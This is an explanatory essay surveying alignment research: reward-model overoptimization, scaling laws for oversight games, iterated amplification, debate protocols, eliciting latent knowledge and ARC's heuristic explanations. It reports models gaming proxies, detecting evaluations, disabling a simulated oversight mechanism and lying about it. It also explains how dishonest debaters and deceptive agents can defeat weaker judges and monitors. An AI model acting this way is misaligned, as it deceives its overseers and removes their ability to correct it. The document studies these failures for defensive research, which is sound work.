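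Nobody has run the experiments in the last two rows. The largest experiment used 60,000 answers, or a d of about 3.2. The researchers had chosen the formula using runs of up to 1,000 answers, so it successfully predicted results beyond the data used to choose it. With a weaker proxy, the true reward peaks much sooner. At b = 0.2, it peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, and the experiments did show the true reward rising and then falling.

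Gao and colleagues think most of the fall comes from answers unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the proxy may learn that longer is better without limit, and selection will then pick some extremely long answers.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, and more comparisons also helped once there were at least about 2,000. This supports Christiano's claim that an imperfect reward can keep working if it becomes more sophisticated along with the system. More surprisingly, a language model with 6 billion parameters exploited the proxy no more than one with 1.2 billion did, and its true reward peaked at almost the same d. The amount of optimisation caused the failure in these experiments. But the researchers compared only two sizes, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warn that their curves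 may not hold for models that are.

Developers can also replace the proxy during training. For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve is d(a − b log d). If developers split the training into k equal rounds and train a new proxy on fresh comparisons before each one, Gao and colleagues calculate that the curve becomes d(a − b log d + b log k). Writing u for d/k, this equals k · u(a − b log u), which is k times the original curve's value at u. Ten rounds would therefore allow ten times the gain before the true reward peaks. This assumes that a and b stay the same, so people must judge answers as well in the tenth round as they did in the first. That is the assumption most likely to fail once the answers are too complicated for people to check.

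### What later work added

Some newer training methods learn directly from preferences and have no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too. A correction that discouraged long answers didn't solve the overoptimization problem and may have made it worse.

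Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. In their mathematical model, the average gain in true reward can't exceed

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true reward among answers, K is the divergence (the square of d), M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. Once K is larger than the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this ceiling and risks exploiting errors in the proxy. The logarithm grows very slowly. Increasing the relevant comparisons, pM, from a thousand to a million raises the ceiling by only about 40%. If people have to supply all those comparisons, feedback becomes a very expensive way to keep up with a more capable system.

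The researchers tested the formula with proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best reward reached, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. The theory also assumes that the pairs for comparison are chosen without knowledge of how good the answers are, so it doesn't cover developers who collect new comparisons about what they see the system starting to do.

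A chatbot that has exploited its proxy may just write long, bad answers, so a falling reward isn't necessarily a catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that the same mechanism becomes catastrophic at high enough capability. They consider an agent that maximises a fixed score based only on outcomes. An untrained robot with an arbitrary goal just falls over, but a superintelligent one with the same goal would rearrange the world to get the highest score, and almost none of the possible arrangements are good for people.

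Under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that optimizes a fixed score based only on outcomes will provably produce catastrophic outcomes unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still yields valuable results, but a developer who does this gives up competitiveness. The proof does not rule out methods in which people keep revising the score or judge actions directly.

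### Why not replace the method when it breaks?

A developer could use a method until it reaches its limit and then switch to a better one. Christiano doubts that people can tell where the limit is, and the curve shows why. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the true reward is 2.4 at both d = 4 and d = 6, but more optimisation raises it at d = 4 and lowers it at d = 6. The developer sees only the proxy's score, which is rising at both points.

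Progress may be too fast for anyone to build a replacement method in time, especially if AI systems do much of the research. The speed of progress is also one of his reasons for requiring security.

Repeatedly replacing alignment methods as learning improves requires continuing alignment research, which can make the whole approach uncompetitive. Christiano would accept this if spending on alignment stayed small compared with spending on capabilities, but he thinks it is very unclear whether it would.

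Alignment work could run short of time as well as money. Suppose a laboratory produces a new generation of models every four months, and its alignment team needs six months to adapt its methods to each one. After three years the laboratory has produced nine generations, and the team has adapted its methods to six. This could happen even if alignment took only 1% of the budget, because some research has to be done in sequence, so doubling the number of people doesn't double its speed.

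Some people expect the problem to get easier as computing gets cheaper. Christiano replies that they should then be able to solve it now, or at least explain how more computing would help. A precise enough explanation would itself be a scalable proposal, though it might need ongoing human effort. This reply works well against vague hopes about computing, but less well against the hope that future AI systems will think of better methods, because nobody can write those methods down yet. However, that plan requires people to be able to trust the systems that propose the methods.

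### Overseers that improve too

If the fixed score is the problem, an obvious fix is an overseer that improves as the system does. Researchers call this scalable oversight, and usually try to achieve it by giving weaker judges AI assistance. Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to measure whether such overseers keep up with the systems they oversee in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025).

Language models played four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from deceiving it or escaping. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer among them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two arguing models is right. In Backdoor Code, the Guard inspects a program for a hidden fault that Houdini may have planted. In Wargames, a monitor tries to prevent an AI from escaping from an imaginary company, while another model narrates what happens.

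The researchers rated the players with Elo, the system used in chess, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to win about 9% of the time. They gave each model a rating for each role in each game and compared these with its general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. They then estimated the chance that oversight would succeed if the overseer's general rating was 400 points below that of the AI system it was overseeing.

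| Game | How skill changed with general capability | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides improved, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Guards improved, Houdinis did not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improved, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guards improved, Houdinis hardly at all | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate looks much better than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The success rates are low even though they already allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model helps align a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. They fall further as the capability gap widens.

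To see when stages help, suppose the target is 800 points above the trusted model, and the game gives Guards a 400-point advantage over equally capable Houdinis. With n stages, Houdini is effectively 800/n − 400 points ahead at each stage.

| Stages | Chance of success at each | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Adding stages makes each one easier but creates more chances to fail, so four stages work best here. If the game favours neither side, extra stages only lower the chance of success. With a 400-point gap, for example, one stage succeeds 9% of the time, and two both succeed less than 6% of the time. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend designing forms of oversight that favour the overseer, preferably with an advantage that grows as both sides improve.

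Their percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts. The researchers told the models to misbehave, so the models were only pretending to escape, which is very different from a real escape. Many of the hidden faults would have been obvious to a person. The calculation also treats the stages as independent, although a mistake at one could make mistakes at the next more or less likely.

Later studies confirm that AI judges struggle with stronger systems, but some of their results conflict with parts of this account. Engels and colleagues found that smarter models planted more faults that worked but didn't hide them better. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested judges and agents from one family of models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, on 200 deceptive and 200 honest records of work for each size of agent. Language-model judges became much less accurate as the agents grew, because larger agents produced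 more convincing fake files and more coherent false reasoning. Formal verification helped most against the largest agents, but it can only check requirements that can be stated precisely, and it is hard to state precisely whether an agent did what the finance director wanted.

The type of judge may matter too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) kept the debater the same and varied the judge. People corrected their judgements but weaker models didn't, even though the human judges were among those furthest behind the debater. Debate may therefore work better for people than the 51.7% figure suggests. But people can't judge everything, and a chain of AI overseers needs AI judges that can benefit from the debate.

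There is little experience outside the laboratory to settle whether a method keeps working as learning improves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading developer using such oversight protocols in production.

### Safeguards that weaken

Other safeguards depend on properties that more capable models may lack. For example, some rely on monitoring a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that monitorability fell in GPT-6 Astra. One model doesn't establish a trend, but the fall suggests that it is risky to rely on a property that developers didn't design and may not be able to preserve.

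Tests have a similar problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading models are starting to reliably use information about their own situation in experiments, which lets them behave differently during evaluations. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. The report calls such examples relatively simple. But a test result is weaker evidence about a model that can recognise the test, so as models become more capable, developers may need better tests just to know as much as they did before.

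### Research that keeps pace

If safeguards weaken with each generation, somebody has to keep repairing them. AI systems could do much of this work, so the supply of alignment research would grow along with the problem. This would answer Christiano's worry about the budget, provided people can tell good research from bad.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) calls that difficulty an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Suppose a laboratory ought to review 100 experiments a month and reviews 80. AI then triples the number that need review, while better tools let the staff review twice as many. The laboratory now reviews 160 out of 300, and the gap has grown from 20 to 140. But the gap can shrink if the tools improve more than the workload grows. A laboratory that can review everything may still decide not to spend the time or money.

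Alignment research is harder to check than most other AI research. If an AI proposes a faster training algorithm, the laboratory can run it and time it. If the AI proposes a way to make models honest, the laboratory needs to know whether the resulting models are honest or have only learned to pass its tests. A subtly misaligned AI could propose a method that only teaches models to pass the tests, and so could a well-meaning AI that had made a mistake.

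*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that the AIs used to oversee other AIs have not been verified as aligned. It calls this a core research gap, which the growing use of AI inside laboratories makes worse. It adds that better oversight techniques can increase risk if developers use them to build systems more capable than people can reliably monitor. A laboratory could therefore spend heavily on oversight research, and its oversight could still fall behind the capabilities of its systems.

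### One generation at a time

A method may not have to work at every level of capability. Rohin Shah suggested in 2019 that if researchers can align the next generation of systems, those systems can help align the generation after them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a similar strategy.

Shah and colleagues' approach covers AI that matches or exceeds the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it leaves new risks from superintelligence for later. They say it doesn't need to be robust to arbitrarily capable systems. They plan for capabilities that could arise "during the next several scales" and expect to test and correct their methods as systems improve. They chose this partly because they think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and more general methods with theoretical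 guarantees may not be ready by then.

Shah and colleagues' main assumption is approximate continuity, meaning that general capabilities shouldn't make a large jump if developers increase computing power and research effort gradually. They accept that automated research could still greatly accelerate progress, leaving people very little calendar time to notice problems, and they expect AI to take on more of the safety work. So Christiano's concern about speed still applies, and the plan relies on AI overseers to address it. According to one commenter on *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, Yudkowsky's main concern is also how capable systems become and how fast, more than whether progress comes in jumps.

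The most serious objection is that each step may hide errors that the next one inherits. An overseer with a blind spot may train a successor with the same blind spot and then find nothing wrong with it, so the later checks add no new information. Christiano describes a similar danger in a passage quoted in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*. The "immune systems" that suppress power-seeking in AI depend on knowing more than the systems they restrain, and once people have to automate them, the immune systems face the same pressures toward power-seeking.

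Shah's comments there suggest a reply. He thinks a broad range of systems are aligned well enough to respect obvious constraints, such as people not wanting to die. A system within that range might help people find and remove its remaining faults, so its successor would be better aligned.

A simple model shows that the disagreement depends on how much hidden error each generation passes on to the next. If one generation has hidden error E, the next inherits a fraction r of it and adds a new amount e, so its error is rE + e. If r is below 1, the error levels off at e/(1 − r), which is 2e when each generation passes on half its errors and 10e when it passes on nine tenths. If r is 1.1, because misaligned systems make their successors slightly worse, the error reaches about 57e after 20 generations and keeps growing. Continuity helps to keep e small, but it doesn't ensure that r is below 1.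 Nobody has measured r for real systems, and measuring it would be difficult because the errors that matter are the ones the overseers miss.

Even if errors don't build up, the total risk of losing control grows with each generation. Engels and colleagues point out that if the chance of losing control is the same at every generation, control has a half-life. At 5% per generation, the chance of still being in control falls below half after 14 generations, and at 1%, after 69. A laboratory that uses AI to speed up its research will go through those generations sooner.

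Shah and colleagues add a second line of defence to alignment. They treat the model as an untrusted insider and use monitoring and access controls to limit the harm it can do. This could catch some inherited errors before they cause a disaster. But they expect monitoring to improve as AI improves, so monitoring helps with an inherited blind spot only if the monitor doesn't have the same one.

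## Proposals meant to satisfy all three

If each generation of AI oversees the next, there must be some reason to expect that one generation's errors won't pass to its successor. In iterated amplification, Christiano's main proposal, each overseer is a person working with several copies of an AI system that the person already trusts. Other researchers hope to make oversight reliable by having AI systems argue with one another, or by examining a model's internal workings to determine what information it contains and what risks it poses.

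### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the training loop for a system that answers questions. Suppose a finance director wants to know whether her company can afford a new warehouse. She can't work this out alone, so she splits it into smaller questions about sales, staffing and loan terms. Copies of the current AI answer those, and she combines their answers. The AI then trains to produce the team's final answer by itself, in one step. In the next round, copies of the improved AI help her, so the team can handle harder questions, and the AI trains to match the team again.

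At first the AI answers at random, so it can learn to answer only the questions the director can answer without help. If all goes well, it eventually approximates an exponentially large team of copies of her. If she splits each question into ten smaller ones, a tree six levels deep has a million copies of her at the bottom. To save the real director's time, a second model learns how she splits questions and combines answers, and takes her place for most of the training.

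*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of the scheme, expresses the hope that the AI will remain aligned with its user while performing as well as the best systems available. The argument is that if the helpers in one round are trying to do what the director wants, the team should be too, and an AI that learns to imitate the team should make a trustworthy helper for the next round. The team also oversees the AI's training, and because it is always a little more capable than the AI, it should be better able to recognise dangerous behaviour. Better learning produces better helpers, so the team improves as well. The company runs only the trained AI, without the tree of helpers.

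Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five toy tasks, such as finding the shortest route between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links. A short program stood in for the human. The AI learned almost as quickly as one trained directly on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, whereas direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

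Training used about twice as much computation per question, because the team had to produce the answers that the AI learned from. If that ratio held at every scale, alignment would always take half the training budget, and the method would fail Christiano's falling-fraction test. But comparing the method with training on known correct answers is harsh, because nobody has such answers for questions beyond human ability. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments also leave open the hardest question, which is whether people can split real problems into manageable pieces.

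The argument that each round preserves alignment can fail in two places. First, a team of well-meaning copies may do something none of them would endorse. One reader objected that the scheme amounts to a bureaucracy of well-behaved agents, which wouldn't necessarily behave well as a whole. Second, the AI may learn something other than what the team was doing.

Hubinger calls this second problem inner alignment and separates it from outer alignment, which is whether the training signal rewards the right things. Amplification mainly addresses the outer problem.

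### Making failures rarer and harder to cause

Christiano proposed two additions to the loop. One, reliability amplification, aims to lower the chance that an aligned system fails. A simple version would take a majority vote among three copies. If each copy fails independently 1% of the time, the majority fails about 0.03% of the time. If an AI trained to imitate the vote is equally reliable, a second vote, among three copies of that AI, cuts the rate to less than one in three million. But copies that learned from the same examples will often fail on the same inputs, so voting helps much less.

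Security amplification aims to make bad inputs harder to find. Christiano wants each round to multiply the attacker's work. If an attack on the original system takes a day, ten rounds would raise that to 1,024 days if each round doubled the time, but only to 11 days if each round added a day.

His candidate method was meta-execution, in which no copy of the system ever sees the whole input. One copy sees a single word of a message, and another sees only a description of how the parts fit together. If a particular phrase would make any copy misbehave, an attacker has to get the copies to assemble that phrase themselves, even though they vary their wording at random.

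The same approach might protect against an argument so persuasive that people accept it for bad reasons. The copies would examine each step separately, then consider whether those steps should have convinced them. An attacker would need an argument that looks sound at every level of review. Christiano wasn't sure whether to call such an argument a vulnerability.

Even in theory, meta-execution removes only the weaknesses the system copied from people, and leaves any that training introduced. Christiano later added a note that it clearly can't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

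### Three techniques for the worst case

Christiano had a separate list of techniques for the weaknesses that training introduces. In *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, the list included adversarial training and ensembles of models that act only when they agree. By February 2018 he had dropped the ensembles and added interpretability and verification. He wanted these techniques to prevent only malign failures, in which a system applies its intelligence to doing something harmful.

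Adversarial training is the red-team loop described earlier. Its weakness is that each new failure may take longer to find than the last. In Christiano's example, finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. A year of searching then finds about 24 failures, and searching a thousand times longer finds only ten more. Widespread use will test a system far more thoroughly than its developers did.

Interpretability means examining a model's internal workings, ideally to see how it would fail before it does. Christiano thinks malign failures may be easier to find this way than other failures. A model gets its intelligence from training, so any part that can plan a theft must have been useful on the training examples. Developers could therefore look for such parts while the model runs on ordinary data. But training away every dangerous pattern they can recognise may select for patterns that they are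 unable to recognise.

Verification means proving mathematically that no input will lead a model to cause a disaster. Large networks may be too complicated for such a proof, which also needs a precise definition of "disaster". Christiano suggests using a slow but trusted overseer as the definition, so that a fast model would be as reliable as the overseer. Amplification could then verify each round against the previous one. One commenter objected that a proof might require consulting the overseer orders of magnitude more often than training does. Christiano replied that this is less clear when the property being verified is easy to satisfy and the task is hard. For example, avoiding theft might use little of a model's capacity.

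*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) applied the first technique to a deliberately simple safety rule. The researchers trained a filter to reject text in which someone gets injured, and built a tool to help people find cases it missed. A red team can only train the filter on cases it recognises. Any reader can recognise an injury, but a plan to manipulate the company's accounts may be much harder to recognise.

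Rohin Shah made a more basic objection in a comment on the repost of *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*. He couldn't see how solving every robustness problem researchers were then working on would make an agent trained by iterated amplification robust. One possible difficulty is the number of model copies involved. If an answer depends on a million copies, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, there is a 63% chance that at least one fails. A technique that works very well on a single model may therefore be far too weak for a whole tree of copies.

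Christiano thinks worst-case performance is one of the most likely reasons that systems built with present methods could turn out to be impossible to align.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI safety via debate in 2018. Two AIs take opposite sides of a question, a person judges the debate, and training rewards the winner.

The judge doesn't have to understand the whole subject. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a large change to a company's software. A second AI claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a single call to a library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library the company uses, and a person can look that up.

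If each round halves the disputed part, an argument of a million steps takes about 20 rounds to reduce to one step. A false argument must contain a false step, so an honest opponent who can always find it will win. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge with limited time can correctly decide any problem in the class PSPACE if the debaters have unlimited computing power. These are the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long.

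Debate uses a second AI to get around a limit on what a weak checker can verify with only one. A 1992 theorem shows that one powerful but untrusted computer can convince a weak checker of the true answer to any problem in PSPACE, and can't convince it of a false one. But this requires a complete mathematical description of the computation, which nobody can write for human judgement. The theorem fails if the computation has to consult a "black box" whose workings the checker can't see.

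Debate would be secure if the opponent found whatever deception the judge missed. It would be competitive because the judge checks little, and scalable because both debaters improve together. All of this depends on honesty being a winning strategy for real AI systems, whose computing power is limited.

### A false argument with a flaw nobody can find

Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 how a dishonest debater can win even when both sides know that it is wrong. For example, a quick test can show that a 600-digit product of two large primes isn't prime. Some number between 2 and its square root must therefore divide it, but the test doesn't show which one.

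The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but it would have to factor the number to find out which. This is so difficult that RSA encryption relies on nobody being able to do it. So the honest debater guesses a range, and the dishonest one splits that range into ten more. If there is one factor to find and every range is equally likely to contain it, the chance that the honest debater guesses correctly six rounds in a row is one in a million.

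The dishonest debater can't find the flaw either, but it doesn't need to, because it has turned an easy question into a long argument that nobody can refute. Barnes also saw such arguments arise unplanned in experiments, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues think some kinds of debate may naturally tend towards them.

### Debate with limited computing power

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid the problem by making the debaters write out the complete reasoning. Suppose a step-by-step procedure solves a problem in T steps, using S units of memory, and sometimes consults human judgement. Their theorem gives a debate in which:

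- the honest debater needs at most O(T log T) steps;
- the judge needs at most O(S log T) steps;
- the judge asks a real person only O(1) questions, a fixed number that doesn't grow with T or S.

Ignoring the constant factors that O notation omits, for a procedure with T = 1,000,000 and S = 1,000, the honest debater would need about 20 million steps and the judge about 20,000. The honest side always wins in this version, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

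The theorem assumes that people always answer the same question the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove versions in which human answers vary randomly, and in which the AI proposes its own solution. In every case, the honest debater needs a good model of human judgement, and the problem must have a solution whose full reasoning people could check if they had enough time.

The method easily meets Christiano's competitive test on human labour, because it needs only a fixed number of human judgements, but it does less well on computation. If the honest debater's work grew as T log T, extra work would make up 95% of the total for a problem of a million steps, and more for longer problems. The requirement to write everything out may matter even more. In the software example, the AI would have to document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible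 criticism in advance, while an unaligned rival could use an effective hunch that it can't explain.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate is designed to keep the short, branching debates without rewarding arguments whose flaws are hard to find. The prover splits its claim into q smaller claims. Its opponent, the estimator, assigns each one a probability instead of choosing one to attack. The prover then picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim, for d levels, until a person judges the last step. The prover earns a reward proportional to the size of each error it identifies in the estimator's probabilities.

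In the prime-number debate, the estimator can give each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no factor. The prover can't tell which range contains the factor, so it will probably pick one where the true answer is "no factor" and the estimate is off by only 0.1. After another round of the same kind, the error is about 0.01, so the dishonest prover gains very little by hiding the flaw.

The theorem has one part for each side. An honest prover can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator. And whatever strategy a prover uses, some estimator can hold its average reward to

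(the chance that the prover's answer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin of error. This estimator needs at most O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²) operations, each of which may call on the prover's own abilities, and n is the length of the question. If training reaches the equilibrium the theorem describes, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε. This requires setting η to ε/ρ^(d+1).

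The guarantee for honest provers assumes that the prover can answer every smaller question in its argument and that the argument is stable. Stability means that if each smaller answer has at most a probability p of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρp of being wrong.

If five studies all support a claim and the majority decides, three of them must be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 5/3. If the claim instead depends on five steps all being right, one error is enough to overturn it, so ρ is 5. The table shows the formulas' values for arguments ten levels deep, with ε set to 1%, so that the prover is right more than 95% of the time.

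| | Majority of five | All five needed |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 5/3 | 5 |
| Reward guaranteed to an honest prover | 1/276 | 1/49 million |
| Questions on which each assumption may fail | 1 in 28,000 | 1 in 4.9 billion |

Long chains of reasoning therefore do badly, and the bound on computation is poor too. For the chain, the bound grows at least 25-fold with each level while the complete argument grows only fivefold, so writing out the whole argument always takes less computation. With majorities, the bound eventually grows more slowly than the argument. But if the hidden constants are 1 and we ignore the length of the question, the debate only takes less computation once the argument reaches about 10^41 steps. The bound is an upper limit for one way of constructing the estimator, and a trained model might need far less computation, but the theorem doesn't show that the method is feasible.

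Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should distrust an unstable argument, meaning one that depends on many uncertain judgements all being exactly right. They also point out that the guarantee against dishonest provers doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument fails even when its conclusion is true. This failure is safe, but the method will perform worse than a rival that can use the conclusion.

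The guarantee against dishonest provers also holds only on average over questions from a fixed distribution. A prover could be honest on almost all of them and still deceive the judge on a rare question that an attacker chooses. So prover-estimator debate doesn't yet meet Christiano's security requirement, even if all its assumptions hold.

An earlier version of the theorem defined stability with conditional probabilities, which made the main proof wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the mistake and are now coauthors of the paper.

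Experiments with language models as both debaters and judges weakly suggest that debate improves judgement on standard questions. The 2025 and 2026 tests described earlier gave more mixed results. All of these experiments test how well judges cope with arguments, and neither theorem covers a judge who is easily misled.

### One AI instead of two

Debate also assumes that the two AIs have similar abilities and that one of them has a reason to tell the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) says both assumptions may be unrealistic and returns to a single AI that has to convince a checker.

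A single AI can't do this for every problem that involves human judgement. If the result depends on a million human answers all being right, the checker can't skip any of them. Chen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be robust, meaning that its result doesn't change if at most a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. To change the result, a dishonest AI must then falsify more than that fraction, and spot checks can catch it. If ε is 1%, the chance of finding a false answer is at least 63% with a hundred random checks and at least 95% with three hundred.

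The hard part is stopping the AI from changing its answers once it knows which ones the checker will look at. Each question may depend on earlier answers, so a small lie can alter what comes later. Chen and colleagues make the AI commit to all its answers at the start by sending a short mathematical summary of them. In their most efficient protocol for robust problems, the checker asks O(1/ε) questions over a fixed number of rounds, but the guarantee only holds against a dishonest AI with limited computing power. Other protocols hold against unlimited computing power but need more checking.

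They argue that robustness is a natural requirement because people make mistakes, and a result that a few mistakes could reverse doesn't mean much. Developers could also add robustness by asking several people and taking the majority answer, but this costs more and wouldn't correct mistakes that most people make.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Amplification and debate are meant to make people better judges of an AI's work. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, has instead looked for a way to use what the AI already knows. In 2021 it described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer.

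Christiano's benchmark system, which predicts next month's financial reports, shows why this is difficult. If an accomplice has altered the records, the reports look normal, but the system's internal state may contain the information that the money is gone. Engineers could add a small network, called a reporter, that reads this internal state and answers questions such as "Is the money in the account?" They would train it on cases where people know the answer.

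Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. One translates what the system knows into plain language, while the other predicts what a person who saw the reports would believe and gives that as its answer. They disagree only when the reports mislead people, and in those cases nobody can provide the right answer to train on.

A method that reliably produced the translator could meet all three requirements. The translator would reveal tampering that had fooled every human observer, and the company could keep its most powerful system and add only that. As the system learned more, the translator would have more to report. ARC has searched for such a method by proposing algorithms and looking for cases where they fail, but it has no general solution. It doesn't expect to find out whether a model is being deceptive by asking it, because the model may not contain that information.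 It hopes honest answers to narrower questions will be enough to judge an action's consequences.

### Estimating disasters before they happen

ARC now works mainly on heuristic explanations, which are mathematical accounts of why a network behaves as it does and are less strict than proofs. ARC has discussed the mathematician Timothy Gowers's question of why mathematicians sometimes believe that an unproved statement is probably true, and it wants to automate similar reasoning about neural networks.

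Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* describes two uses for an explanation of a model's normal behaviour. It could show when a new input makes the model act for unusual reasons, and it could help estimate the probability of a disaster too rare to appear in tests.

As the invoice tests showed, measuring such rare failures by sampling takes an enormous number of runs. If a model fails once in a million runs, a developer would need around 100 million runs to estimate the rate to within about 10%. But if the network's structure shows that it fails only when an invoice has 20 independent features, each present in half of all invoices, the developer can multiply the probabilities to get 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million, without observing a failure. Real features depend on one another, so a useful explanation must also account for those dependencies.

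Hilton (2025) argues in *Low probability estimation* that such rare failures matter because a change in conditions can make them common. For example, a deceptive model might behave well until it detects that the year is 2032, so its failure could be extremely rare in today's tests but happen every day once that year arrives. Hilton's team has tried several estimation methods on language models with one to four layers, which are tiny by current standards.

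In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a more specific goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. ARC also introduced a "matching sampling principle", a partly formal version of the belief behind this work. The method should study the network's structure and be certain to estimate its outputs at least as accurately as sampling does. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* describes this as a clearer goal for interpretability than the older one of producing explanations people can understand.

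The compute needed for sampling is a sensible limit because developers already use that much in training, when they run a network on successive batches of examples and adjust it after each one. If estimating the risk of disaster takes as much compute as each batch, adding an estimate to every step only doubles the total. If the estimate had to consider every pair of connections, a network 100 times larger would take 100 times more compute to run but 10,000 times more to analyse, and the share used for safety would approach 100%. Matching the compute used for sampling prevents this rise, but the share will fall towards zero only if, as networks grow, the estimates come to need less compute than sampling or developers need them less often.

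Work on mathematical test cases has progressed. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reports fairly general methods that compete with sampling on problems involving averages of random products. The chance that an invoice has all 20 dangerous features is a simple example of such an average. If each feature is scored 1 when present and 0 when absent, the product of the scores is 1 only when all 20 are present. ARC has also proved theorems about when a defender can detect a hidden backdoor in a model. None of this work yet provides reliable estimates for a large language model.

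A good estimate would improve security when conditions change. If a failure has a probability of one in a trillion, and no input becomes more than a million times as common under the new conditions, the risk can't exceed one in a million. As with the invoices, this limit doesn't apply when an attacker chooses the input. ARC would then have to show that no input causes the failure, or that finding such an input is too difficult.

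To estimate the probability of a disaster, developers also need a way to recognise one. Real models learn from data about the world, so explaining what they do means explaining many regularities that nobody has described mathematically.

A former ARC researcher raises another difficulty in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*. An explanation can't cover everything in a network, so it has to leave out countless details that don't affect the model's ordinary performance. Yet it has to include any hidden scheming, even if that doesn't affect ordinary performance either. The researcher saw no way to ensure that an explanation would include the right details. Someone who has since returned to ARC claimed in a reply that most of these questions had much clearer answers in 2026 than in 2025, but did not promise that critics would find the answers comforting. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's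 executive director calls the research an ambitious bet.

### How far each proposal gets

The table compares each proposal with Christiano's requirements. "Proved" means proved under the assumptions described above. These proofs cover the rules of a protocol, but not whether training will produce a model that follows the honest strategy.

| Proposal | Secure | Competitive | Scalable |
|---|---|---|---|
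| Iterated amplification | Open | Supported by experiment, on toy tasks | Open |
| Adversarial training | Supported by experiment, against familiar attacks | Open | Open |
| Interpretability and verification | Open | Open | Open |
| Original debate (2018) | Proved, for debaters with unlimited computing power | Open | Proved, for debaters with unlimited computing power |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Proved, against a dishonest debater | Proved for human labour, open for computation | Proved, if the AI can write out its full reasoning |
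| Prover-estimator debate | Open, because the guarantee is an average | Open, because the proved bound is so large | Proved, for stable arguments |
| Single-AI proofs | Proved, for robust problems | Proved for the checker's work, open for the AI's | Proved, for robust problems |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Open | Open | Open |
| Heuristic explanations | Open | Open for trained networks | Open |

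## What the impossibility theorems rule out

Nobody has shown that any of these proposals meets all three requirements, and perhaps none can. Researchers have published quite a few impossibility theorems about AI safety, which prove that no system can have a given set of properties at once under stated assumptions. But each theorem covers only systems that satisfy its assumptions, so developers may be able to avoid this limit by building a different kind of system. The properties it covers may also differ from Christiano's three requirements.

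### Helping a defender but not an attacker

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how a colleague might try to make her unhappy, so she can prepare. The answer would be just as useful to someone who wanted to upset a colleague. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) asks whether a sufficiently clever AI could avoid this problem by finding advice that helps only people with good intentions.

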